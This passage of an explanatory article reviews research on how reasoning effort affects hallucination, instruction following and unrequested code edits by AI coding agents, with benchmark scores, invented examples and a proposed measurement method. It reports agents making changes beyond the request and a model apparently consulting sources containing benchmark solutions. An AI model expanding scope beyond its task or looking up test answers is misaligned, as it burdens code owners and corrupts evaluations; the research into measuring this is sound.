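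Some of the unsupported material may start in the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) examined small reasoning models that answered questions about a supplied text, and found that statements the text did not support were more common in the reasoning than in the answers. The models seem to leave out some of these statements when they write the answer.

### Facts recalled from memory

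Faithfulness to a source is different from factual accuracy. If a summary adds a correct date that isn't in the document, it is accurate but unfaithful. Higher effort may therefore help when the model has to recall facts, even if it harms some summaries.

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, giving it each paper's title, abstract and publication details but no search tool. They looked for every reference in bibliographic databases. On average, 78.3% of the references in a list matched a real publication at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. The gain of 6.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 7.3, and the rate rose in every research field they show.

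The prompt fixed the number of references, so higher effort could do little to lengthen the lists. It did lengthen the summaries of the model's reasoning, from a median of 74 words to 248. The longer summaries more often described checks of authors, titles and dates, but at a given effort level, lists were no more accurate when their summaries described more checking. Mobini and colleagues therefore show that higher effort improved accuracy, but not that the described checks caused the improvement. They tested whether the references exist, so their results don't show whether higher effort also made the references more relevant.

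### Following exact instructions

Many requests specify the form of the reply, such as its length or closing words. Senthil Kumar used IFEval to test how well models follow these instructions. IFEval has 541 prompts containing 25 types of requirement that software can check. Each Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, answered the same prompts with thinking on and off.

Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. A much larger share of prompts, 10% to 20%, changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance rose by 5.3 points for requirements that involve planning the whole reply, such as a total word count or a number of highlighted sections. It fell by 8.5 points for requirements that one stray word or character can break, such as avoiding commas or ending on an exact phrase.

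Senthil Kumar sorted the requirements into these groups after seeing how the Qwen3 models did on them, which partly explains the contrast. Testing the same groups on other models is fairer. With thinking, four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning group and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points on the exact-form group. Their overall scores stayed level or rose slightly, so the pattern doesn't depend on thinking lowering the overall score.

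Longer replies have more chances to break an exact-form requirement, for example with a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of replies with similar lengths, the loss on these requirements shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3. Length probably explains much of the loss, but how much is uncertain because this comparison leaves out the replies whose length changed most.

This study is often relevant to users who want a fixed format, but it is less informative about tangents. Some of the errors it counts, such as extra text after a required closing phrase, are unrequested material, but others, such as a forbidden comma, are only slips. The results also come from small open models with thinking either on or off, so they don't show what happens between high and max effort.

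*Effort is a trade, not a dial*, a training page that summarises this study and Yuan and Zhang's, advises users to turn reasoning down when they need to keep to a word count. This study suggests the opposite, since word counts were in the group that improved with thinking.

### What conciseness instructions achieve and cost

If effort is a poor control for reply length, the prompt is an alternative. Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models, so Anthropic recommends a short instruction to keep caveats brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. Anthropic calls this instruction effective but gives no figures. For documents that the model writes to disk, it suggests a separate instruction to cover the substance without filler sections or redundant summaries.

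Asking for brevity can improve accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested large models on problems where they do worse than small ones. The large models answered 66.5% of the problems correctly when asked to be brief and 61.7% when told to give only the answer. The study concludes that some visible reasoning helped on these problems, but that models write too much by default. Asking for brevity may not help on other problems, because the study chose ones on which large models do unusually badly.

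Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a strict length limit can also lower quality. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

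Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction combined with other prompt changes, so the 25-word and 100-word limits may not be solely responsible. The drop was also modest, at 3% on one evaluation. Such limits could still plausibly hurt, because the model can use text between tool calls as notes for later steps, and Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort, and waits were much shorter. But users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

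An instruction can limit what the model adds without setting a word count. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that telling models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary changes, and the same might work for prose. Anthropic suggests telling Claude Opus 5 to mention any better approach it sees in a sentence and continue with the task as asked.

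## Unrequested changes in coding tasks

Coding agents choose which files to read, what to check and what to change, so more effort can lead to unrequested edits. At higher effort, Claude reads more files and runs more checks, and any of these may reveal something that looks worth fixing. A programmer who notices a second fault while fixing the first would often just report it, but an agent may fix it as part of the same task.

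### From one character to four files

A small fix can grow into a larger one. In the invented web shop example, the agent first fixes the delivery bug by changing one character, then keeps making changes that weren't requested.

| What the agent notices | What it changes | Files changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison excludes orders of exactly 50 euros | Replaces `>` with `>=` | 1 |
| The basket page also contains the figure 50, in a message about free delivery | Moves the figure to a settings file that both places read | 3 |
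| The function's name, `check_total`, is vague | Renames it | 3 |
| A negative total would give a strange result | Adds a safeguard | 3 |
| The delivery test fails because it uses the function's old name | Rewrites the test | 4 |

Each change has a reason that would sound sensible in a code review, but the request needed only the first change. Renaming the function broke a working test, which created more work.

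The evidence for this chain is uneven. Sun and colleagues confirmed the extra checking by counting verification steps, but those counts don't show whether a model also changes more code. Measuring that requires a test that examines the patch itself.

### How FrontierCode scores a patch

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch, which is a higher standard than whether the patch works (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The full set, Extended, has 150 tasks. Main contains the hardest 100, and Diamond the hardest 50.

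The agent receives a short task description and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. In one published example, the rules require the agent to add or edit tests unless an existing test already covers the change, so a new test in that project is part of the request.

Each task has its own list of criteria. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem, and other checks cover the project's build and formatting. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. A language model reviews the code's quality.

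FrontierCode also checks scope, using up to three kinds of limit:

- **Files:** which files the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete.
- **Size:** how many lines or files it may change, or by how much the code may grow.
- **Location:** whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function. A language model judges this.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a fault that would stop the maintainer from accepting the patch, and it can concern scope as well as correctness. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets:

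`score = weight of criteria passed / weight of all criteria`

With invented criteria and weights, the delivery bug might be scored like this:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | One-character patch | Four-file patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden delivery tests pass | Blocker | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| The rest of the shop still works | Blocker | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Changes only the delivery file and its test | Blocker | 1 | Pass | Fail |
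| The agent's own test detects the original bug | Non-blocker | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| The code is readable | Non-blocker | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| **Score** | | | **80%** | **0%** |

The four-file patch fixes the bug and meets criteria worth 9 of the 10 points. It would score 90% if the scope limit were a non-blocker, but as a blocker the limit reduces the score to zero. (The new function name need not cause a failure, because FrontierCode can use a language model to adapt its tests to such differences.)

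Cognition runs each model five times per task at every available effort level and averages the scores. Suppose three runs at max effort score 100% and two score 0% because they produce the four-file patch. The average is 60%. It would also be 60% if those two runs had failed the hidden tests, so readers can't tell from the average whether the model made unrequested changes or got the fix wrong.

Some blockers have little to do with either. One task requires all warnings to be printed through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a longer warning and kept the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the new function would have affected only part of the message.

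### Scores at different effort levels

Higher effort affects FrontierCode scores very differently from model to model. The blog Critical Insights describes Cognition's chart for the Diamond set, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that model's results on the two larger sets.

| Model | Set | Effect of effort on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Diamond | Rises from about 11.5% at low to about 31% at max |
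| GPT-5.5 | Diamond | Stays at about 5% to 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Diamond | Falls slightly from xhigh to max |
| Claude Opus 5 | Main | Best at medium (53.4%), with a decline above high |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extended | Best at medium (63.6%) |

The figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are not directly comparable. Opus 5's come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, while the Diamond chart dates from shortly after the original release. Diamond is also harder, which leaves more room for extra thinking to help. On version 1.1 of Main, Fable 5's best score is 53.5% and Opus 5's is 53.4%.

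Fable 5's rise shows that high effort doesn't inevitably lead to patches that maintainers would reject, but not that the model stayed closer to the request. It may have solved many more tasks while also making more unneeded changes. When a benchmark combines correctness and scope in one score, that score can rise with ability even if the model makes more unneeded changes.

LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists the effort level at which each model scored highest, using Cognition's data for most of the models. Of the 15 models with a named level, six did best at medium, including Claude Opus 5.5, and six at max, including GPT-6 Astra. The list shows only the peaks, so a model that did best at medium may have scored only a fraction of a point lower at the next level. Choosing the best of several averages also favours levels that had lucky runs.

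### Did out-of-scope changes cause Opus 5's decline?

Anthropic attributes the decline to scope expansion. It reports that at effort settings above high, Opus 5 tended to make more changes than the task required, such as refactoring or other edits to improve the codebase. FrontierCode penalises such changes even when they are good. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. The published scores do not include this instruction.

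This is the most direct evidence that higher effort can increase scope expansion, because Anthropic can read the patches and the instruction targets the suspected cause. If the model had simply been reasoning worse, telling it to stay in scope would probably not have helped much.

Anthropic also reports results for Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks, and mentions no penalty there for extra changes. The score rose from 25% at low effort to 39% at high and 44.4% at xhigh, then levelled off at 43% at max, so Opus 5's general ability doesn't seem to decline above high. This supports Anthropic's explanation only indirectly, because the tasks are different.

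Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would confirm this explanation. It doesn't break results down by criterion, so outsiders can't see how many patches failed a scope check at medium, xhigh or max effort. It also doesn't say how many failed tasks passed once the instruction was added, or how the instruction affected the score at medium effort. If the instruction raised the medium score as much as it raised the scores at higher effort, the gap between the levels would remain.

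Chance may also explain some of the recovery. Tasks on which a model did worse at high effort will include some where it was unlucky, and those would tend to improve on a second attempt even with the original prompt. Anthropic does not mention repeating the tasks without the instruction, which would have shown the size of this effect.

Another possible cause is internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives zero to runs that its graders flag for consulting sources that contain the solution. If Opus 5 looked up solutions more often at higher effort, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Sun and colleagues' tests, it could have lost points this way without changing any extra files. Nothing published shows that it did, but a breakdown of scores by criterion and by reason for each zero would show whether this happened.

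Even a breakdown of failures by type could be misleading if an unneeded edit causes a test to fail. Suppose an agent adds an unrequested safeguard to a web shop, and a hidden test fails because the safeguard rejects a legitimate refund. FrontierCode would record an error in behaviour, although scope expansion caused it. Someone would need to undo the extra edit and rerun the test to confirm the cause.

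### Latitude's 155 runs

Latitude, a company that sells tools for AI agents, ran a small test after a Reddit post claimed that Opus 5 gets worse at coding above high effort. Latitude was interested in the suggestion that the model lost points at max effort through unrequested refactoring. It first published its prediction that scores would peak at the middle effort levels and fall at the top.

Latitude's experiment had two setups. In the first, the agent could see and run the tests while it worked on six bugs, with three attempts per bug at each effort level. In the second, Latitude removed the tests and gave the agent only the code and a report of a single bug, with 13 attempts at each effort level.

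| Effort | Solved with tests available | Solved without tests |
|---|---|---|
| low | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| medium | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| high | 18 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| xhigh | 18 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| max | 18 of 18 | 8 of 13 |

With tests available, every attempt succeeded, but max effort cost 1.9 times as much per solved bug as low effort. The tasks were too easy to show whether max effort helped or hurt correctness. Latitude did not report the size of the patches, so the extra work at max effort could have included harmless but unneeded edits.

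Without tests, higher effort clearly helped. The bug was in a wrapper that should run a piece of code only once but could run it twice. The correct fix is a five-line guard in the wrapper's file. In failed runs, the model usually diagnosed the problem correctly, but then rewrote a different file that handles events for the whole program. This changed a return value that the hidden tests checked. In successful runs at max effort, the model went back to the wrapper, added the guard and left the event-handling file unchanged.

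Higher effort reduced scope expansion on this bug, the opposite of what Anthropic describes on FrontierCode. Latitude suggests the difference comes from the prompt, which told the agent to "Change as little as possible" and warned that unrelated edits might fail the tests. If effort mainly makes a model follow its instructions more closely, higher effort would reduce unrequested changes when the prompt limits the scope and could increase them when it doesn't. Latitude did not test this explanation by removing the instruction.

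The difference between low and max effort is too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.0017), but it comes from one bug, on which the broader change happens to be penalized. Latitude chose that bug because it was the only task in its set that had ever separated models. Latitude also dismisses the FrontierCode decline as noise, citing scores of 44.4% at xhigh and 43.3% at max. Those appear to be Anthropic's FrontierBench figures, so they do not show that the FrontierCode decline is noise.

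### Patches compared with a known minimal fix

Researchers can measure unneeded edits most precisely when they know the smallest correct fix in advance. *When Models Edit Too Much* inserts one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so the minimal fix is to reverse those bugs. Half of the fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

The study compares each working repair with that fix by counting token edits (insertions, deletions and replacements) and dividing by the length of the longer version of the function:

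`excess = share of tokens the model edits − share the minimal fix edits`

Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The minimal fix has a share of 0.01. If a model makes 30 token edits and its version is 120 tokens long, its share is 0.25 and its excess is 0.24.

In one task, only one line needed correcting, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Its patch and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Among the models that always solved this task, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

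The study also labelled the most common kinds of change in 530 repairs with a high excess, allowing several labels per repair. About 64% of these repairs added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the problem in a different way instead of making a local fix to the existing code. The model changed what the function returned or did in 35% of them and added features such as plots or reports in 24%.

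A high excess usually means the changes were unnecessary. In a manual review of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unneeded edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

Most models ran both with and without reasoning, and the reasoning versions used the highest available effort. GPT-5 offers a closer comparison because its two versions ran at minimal and high effort. The models also received the task with and without an extra clause, which asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible. These are the average excess figures for six of them:

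| Model | No clause, little or no reasoning | No clause, highest effort | Clause, little or no reasoning | Clause, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.397 | 0.438 | 0.270 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.285 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

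Latitude's explanation fits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but does not hold in general. More reasoning made these two models' edits larger without the clause and smaller with it. Among all the models tested in both forms, five show this pattern and four show the opposite, often by tiny amounts. Each average also covers only successful repairs, so the versions of a model are not always compared on the same tasks.

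The excess depended much more on the model than on the amount of reasoning. At the highest effort and without the clause, GPT-5.5's excess was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. However, the models repaired short functions without exploring a project, so the chain in the web shop, where reading one file leads to changes in another, could not occur.

### What agents add in larger projects

Real projects rarely have a single known minimal fix. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, instead test whether each part of a finished patch is necessary. They split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undo one block at a time and run the task's tests again. If a test fails, the patch needed that block. The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision:

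`NP = needed blocks / all blocks`

In their example, a function that reads dates raises an error on empty text when it should return nothing. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an extra check on the input's type, a line that logs debugging information, and a renamed variable. Only undoing the fix makes a test fail, so NP is 1/4.

Goel and colleagues applied this method to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers. Most of the difference came from tests. For code alone, the ratio was 0.86, so the models typically changed slightly less code than the developers.

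Of the blocks that were unneeded or could not be judged by the tests, 61% were themselves tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation. Many owners would welcome these tests, which caught 68% of the small bugs that Goel and colleagues inserted to check them. Measuring scope expansion by patch length would therefore count a lot of useful work as drift.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in each patch were unneeded. In further tests, undoing these blocks changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for example by altering which inputs caused an error.

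Whether agents over-edit more than developers depends on how strictly the study defines "needed":

| Definition of a needed code block | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The task's tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The agents do slightly better by the first definition and worse by the second. The second accounts for useful behaviour that the tests miss, but it favours the developers because their patch is the standard. These results suggest that agents leave a modest amount of unneeded code on these tasks.

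Undoing blocks one at a time can also make an unneeded refactor look necessary. In the web shop, the agent renamed a function and updated the basket page to use the new name. Undoing either change alone would break the program, so each would count as needed, even though the owner could do without both.

Goel and colleagues also traced when the agents wrote the unneeded code. The agents produced 83% of it while writing or applying their fixes, 11% in later revisions, and only 4% while exploring or debugging. Many agents kept editing after their own tests first passed, but stopping them at that point would have raised the share of needed code in their patches only from 70.0% to 71.0%. The later edits mostly affected tests and documentation, or cancelled each other out.

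The unneeded code in these patches was usually part of the fix from the start, unlike in the web shop example, where the agent makes a minimal fix and then adds to it. Goel and colleagues did not compare effort levels, but if higher effort adds unneeded code, it may do so mainly by leading the agent to plan a broader fix.

The pattern differs on DeepSWE, where the tasks are to build new features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits there, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (the rank correlation between success rate and NP was −0.59). A request for a new feature leaves more decisions to the agent than a bug report does, so a capable agent has more room to add things.

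### Remedies

Lowering the effort is the simplest remedy, but it has mixed results. Opus 5 scored best on FrontierCode at medium effort, yet at low or medium effort it never solved Latitude's bug without tests. Latitude recommends lowering the effort if the agent can run tests to check its work. This is a reasonable way to save money, but tests do not catch harmless extra edits.

Explicit scope instructions have more support, at least for small repairs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, the clause about keeping the original code reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The average fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of correct repairs rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Stricter wording had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, the one model that received several versions:

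| Instruction | Correct repairs | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

A three-line limit suits these bugs because every fix is tiny. In a real project, the owner often doesn't know how large the fix should be, and too low a limit could lead to an incomplete fix.

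The evidence from whole projects is less consistent. Anthropic's instruction recovered most of the affected FrontierCode tasks, but Goel and colleagues cite earlier work by Luo and colleagues in which prompts for minimal changes barely helped. Latitude's prompt contained such an instruction, and most runs still rewrote the wrong file. An agent that traces the fault to a shared file can treat editing that file as part of the task. None of these tests ran the same project tasks at every effort level, with and without a scope instruction, so they can't show whether the instruction matters more at max effort than at medium.

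Removing redundant checks can save a lot of money. In *The Northern Summer Frontier Models*, the blogger velimattiv (2026) gave Opus 5 the same feature request five times. In two of the runs, the model also reviewed its own work in a separate step. All five patches passed an automated review on the first attempt. The average cost was $39.70 with the self-review step and $14.49 without it, and the time fell from 72 minutes to 31.

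The extra step mostly led Opus 5 to add polish and protection for unusual cases, which velimattiv describes as arguably scope creep. But with the step, Opus 5 also found a real weakness that let software holding an access token approve a new device, when a person was supposed to do so. Two of the three runs without the step left this weakness in place, following the project's existing code. An owner might well want to hear about it, even if fixing it was not requested.

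Claude Fable 5 needed a second round of review when it worked without the step, so the check was useful for that model, though apparently redundant for the other. Each result comes from a single run, and the comparison covers only one feature. The comparison also varied the instructions rather than the effort level, much like Martin's test of "verify twice".

Another option is to clean up the patch afterwards. Goel and colleagues had models justify every change in a finished patch and drop the ones they could not justify. About two thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code, and their deletions broke 1.8% of the patches. An automatic method removed any block of code if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11%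 of the patches stopped solving the task. A list of suspect changes for the owner to review would be safer than automatic deletion.

Developers can also train models to make smaller edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received a reward of −0.2 for a failed repair, and this for a correct one:

`reward = 0.1 − excess`

A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore received a lower reward than a failed one. On kinds of bug that were not in the training data, a model trained only for correctness solved 73.5% of tasks with an average excess of 0.189. The model trained with the full reward solved 78.2% with an excess of 0.050. On real bugs in Java, a language absent from this training, the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 while the success rate stayed at around 7%. This is good evidence that models keep making unneeded edits when the grader ignores them,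 and that a reward that penalizes these edits can reduce them, at least in a small model repairing short functions.

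## How to measure tangents against a task-focused baseline

A researcher can test whether higher effort causes more tangents by running the same tasks at every effort level and comparing each response with a task-focused baseline, a response that does everything the user asked for and nothing more. Published studies have used most parts of this test separately, including minimal baselines, blinded raters and paired statistics. The four labels and two tangent measures described below are proposals, as is combining all these parts and applying them across effort levels.

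### Tasks and baselines

The most useful tasks have a scope that two careful people would define the same way, such as "fix the delivery charge on orders of exactly 50 euros" rather than "improve the checkout."

The rules Borisov and colleagues set for their shortest sufficient answers also work here. Each prompt has one task and one correct answer, and the baseline is so short that removing anything would make it wrong or unclear. If reviewers keep disagreeing about a baseline, the prompt has to be rewritten or dropped.

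For code, a researcher can insert a bug into a working program, as *When Models Edit Too Much* does, so that the baseline is the edit that reverses it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) includes tasks with an even clearer baseline, because the issue is already resolved and the right patch is empty. Any code change is then surplus, although the study ignores changes to comments, documentation and tests.

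Larger tasks rarely have one best solution. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) calls a reference patch "a comparison point, not a prescribed patch size", because an extra file may contain code that the feature needs. Two people could therefore write baselines independently, and raters could accept anything that either baseline requires. The task set should also include some tasks where detail is welcome, such as writing a tutorial, or the test will favour models that are always terse. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such tasks as a control group, but the first version of their benchmark has none.

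A task is only useful if it can reveal drift. Before admitting any of the 500 scenarios in *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran cautious, moderate and overeager scripts on it, and kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one. A simpler check is to write one deliberately rambling response per task and confirm that raters score it worse than the baseline.

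### Running the tasks and hiding the effort level

With 40 tasks, five effort levels and five runs of each task at each level, the test produces 1,000 responses. The prompt, the tools and the program that runs the agent have to stay the same throughout. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent program. Changing the program could therefore easily hide an effect of effort or be mistaken for one.

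Before rating begins, software should remove the effort level, timings and token counts from the responses and shuffle them. This can't hide the level completely, because a very long response suggests high effort. Instead of whole responses, raters can judge one small piece at a time, with pieces from different levels mixed together, but they still need to see enough of the response to understand each piece.

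*When Models Edit Too Much* checked its measure, a patch's excess over a known fix, against the judgment of three experienced developers. They compared 100 pairs of working patches without knowing which models wrote them or how the patches had scored. When a majority preferred one patch, they chose the one with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original code. This is good evidence that the measure captures what developers dislike, at least in short functions.

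Goel and colleagues have prepared a procedure closer to the one needed here. Annotators see the bug report and the full patch with one block highlighted, but not the model's name or the automatic verdict. They label the block "required", "over-editing" or "unsure" and give a one-sentence reason. So far, only model judges have labelled the 80 blocks, so the procedure is still untested with human annotators.

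### Dividing a response into units

Reasoning, answers and actions need separate counts, because a sentence and a file edit are not comparable. In reasoning, a unit can be one step or line of argument. In an answer, it can be one statement, so a sentence that reports a fix and also recommends a courier counts as two. In actions, each tool call that reads, searches or runs something is a unit.

For edits, the units can be the blocks of changed lines that Goel and colleagues use. They count blocks separated by a single unchanged line as one unit, and a new file as one unit. The researcher has to choose a counting rule before looking at the results, since splitting one long digression into ten units would multiply its weight.

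Raters then give each unit one of four labels:

- **Required:** the request asks for it directly.
- **Supporting:** it helps to produce or check something required.
- **Unrequested but useful:** it goes beyond the request, but the user would probably want it.
- **Irrelevant:** it goes beyond the request and has no clear value to the user.

The last two are off-request, which makes them tangents. In the web shop, a high-effort response to the delivery bug might look like this:

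| Part | Unit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Identifies the wrong operator | Required |
| Reasoning | Considers whether rounding affects the total | Supporting |
| Reasoning | Plans a discount page | Irrelevant |
| Action | Opens the delivery file | Supporting |
| Action | Changes `>` to `>=` | Required |
| Action | Runs the delivery test | Supporting |
| Action | Adds a safeguard against impossible totals | Irrelevant |
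| Answer | Reports the fix | Required |
| Answer | Mentions the same mistake in the voucher rule | Unrequested but useful |
| Answer | Gives advice on delivery thresholds and sales | Irrelevant |

If the agent ran the delivery test three more times, each run would still count as supporting. The repeats would increase the excess over the baseline but not the number of tangents.

### Tangent rate, tangent share and excess

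Three measures follow from the labels:

`tangent rate = responses with at least one off-request unit / all responses`

`tangent share = off-request units / all units`

`excess over baseline = units in the response − units in the baseline`

In the example above, the tangent share is 1/3 for reasoning, 1/4 for actions and 2/3 for the answer. The baseline contains three actions (opening the file, making the change and running the test), so the excess is one action.

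Excess reasoning is harder to define, because nobody can specify in advance how much a particular model needs for a task. Comparing the amount of reasoning between effort levels is simpler.

Each measure can mislead if reported alone. Tangent rate tends to rise with response length even if each unit is no more likely to be off-request. If each unit independently has a 2% chance of being off-request, a 10-unit response has an 18% chance of containing a tangent, and a 40-unit response has a 55% chance.

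Tangent share has the opposite weakness, because extra supporting work lowers it. If an agent adds the same unneeded safeguard at both effort levels but runs many more tests at high effort, its tangent share will be lower at high effort, even though the owner gets the same unwanted edit.

The next example, also invented, shows total length rising while tangent share stays flat. The baseline is a summary of eight sentences, each containing one statement:

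| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 10 | 30 |
| Off-request sentences | 1 | 3 |
| Tangent share | 10% | 10% |
| Excess over baseline | 2 | 22 |

The high-effort summary is much too long, but the proportion of tangents has not changed. Most of the added text is repetition or detail about the requested subject. The user still has to read three off-request sentences instead of one, so the number of off-request units is worth reporting as well as their share. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an agent's reasoning, where the amount of work grew much faster than the share that was waste.

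A measure based on length would treat all 20 extra sentences alike. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTHINKBENCH*, combine accuracy `A` with token efficiency `E`, which is 1 for the shortest average response in a comparison and 0 for the longest:

`Overthinking Score = 2 × A × E / (A + E)`

Despite the name, a higher score is better. It takes little compute and is useful for arithmetic, but a necessary explanation would lower it as much as a digression of the same length. One Phi-4 reasoning model in that study used about 18 times as many tokens as the ordinary version and was less accurate. Yet limiting the reasoning model to 1,024 tokens lowered its accuracy from 69.5% to 44.3%, so it evidently needed much of its long output.

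Patch length doesn't distinguish scope creep from wordy code, which can still do only what the user asked. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), two model judges examined working patches that were longer than the human ones. They found scope creep in 50% to 65% of them and needlessly wordy code in about 60%.

Counting what the response leaves out is also important, because an agent could otherwise score well on tangents by doing half the task. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study, records expected, omitted and extra edits, and summarises them as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's edits that were expected, so it falls when the agent makes extra ones. Recall is the share of the expected edits that the agent made, so omissions lower it.

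### A comparison of low and high effort

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, five times each at low and at high effort, and raters label its actions. This table gives invented tangent shares, each averaged over the five runs:

| Task | Low effort | High effort | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | +6 |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | +2 |
| 3 | 8% | 7% | −1 |
| 4 | 6% | 18% | +12 |
| 5 | 2% | 5% | +3 |
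| 6 | 10% | 14% | +4 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 8 | 5% | 13% | +8 |
| 9 | 12% | 11% | −1 |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | +7 |
| **Average** | **5%** | **9%** | **+4** |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the uncertainty. The researcher first averages the repeated runs of each task, then takes the difference between the two levels on each task, and treats those ten differences as the data:

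`standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of tasks)`

The standard deviation is 4.27 points, so the standard error is 4.27/√10, or 1.35. For ten tasks, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average. (Miller's multiplier of 1.96 is for large test sets.) The interval is 4.0 ± 3.1 points, or 0.9 to 7.1. Higher effort probably does increase the tangent share in this example, but the increase could be barely noticeable or larger than the low-effort share.

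Pairing the results by task matters because some tasks lead to more tangents than others at any effort level. If the researcher treated the two averages as coming from different sets of tasks, the interval would run from −0.6 to 8.6, and the result would be inconclusive because that range includes zero.

A more tempting mistake is to treat all 50 pairs of runs as independent. If the five runs of each task had given identical results, repeating them would have added no information, but pooling all 50 pairs would still narrow the interval to between 2.8 and 5.2. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids the problem by resampling whole groups of related results. A researcher could do the same here by repeatedly drawing ten tasks at random, with replacement, and keeping each task's runs together. With so few tasks, though,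 the resulting interval tends to be too narrow.

Tasks can be related too. If four of the ten bugs come from the same project, they partly repeat the same evidence, so the calculation has to group them by project. Miller found that ignoring the grouping in real test sets with related questions could shrink the standard error to a third of its correct size.

The other measures help to interpret the four-point increase. Suppose 14 of the 50 low-effort responses and 27 of the 50 high-effort responses contain at least one off-request action, so the tangent rate rises from 28% to 54%. If the baselines average 12 actions and the responses average 15 at low effort and 24 at high effort, the excess rises from 3 to 12. If the average number of off-request actions rises only from 0.8 to 2.2, most of the nine additional actions are supporting work, such as extra tests, and overthinking has grown more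 than scope expansion.

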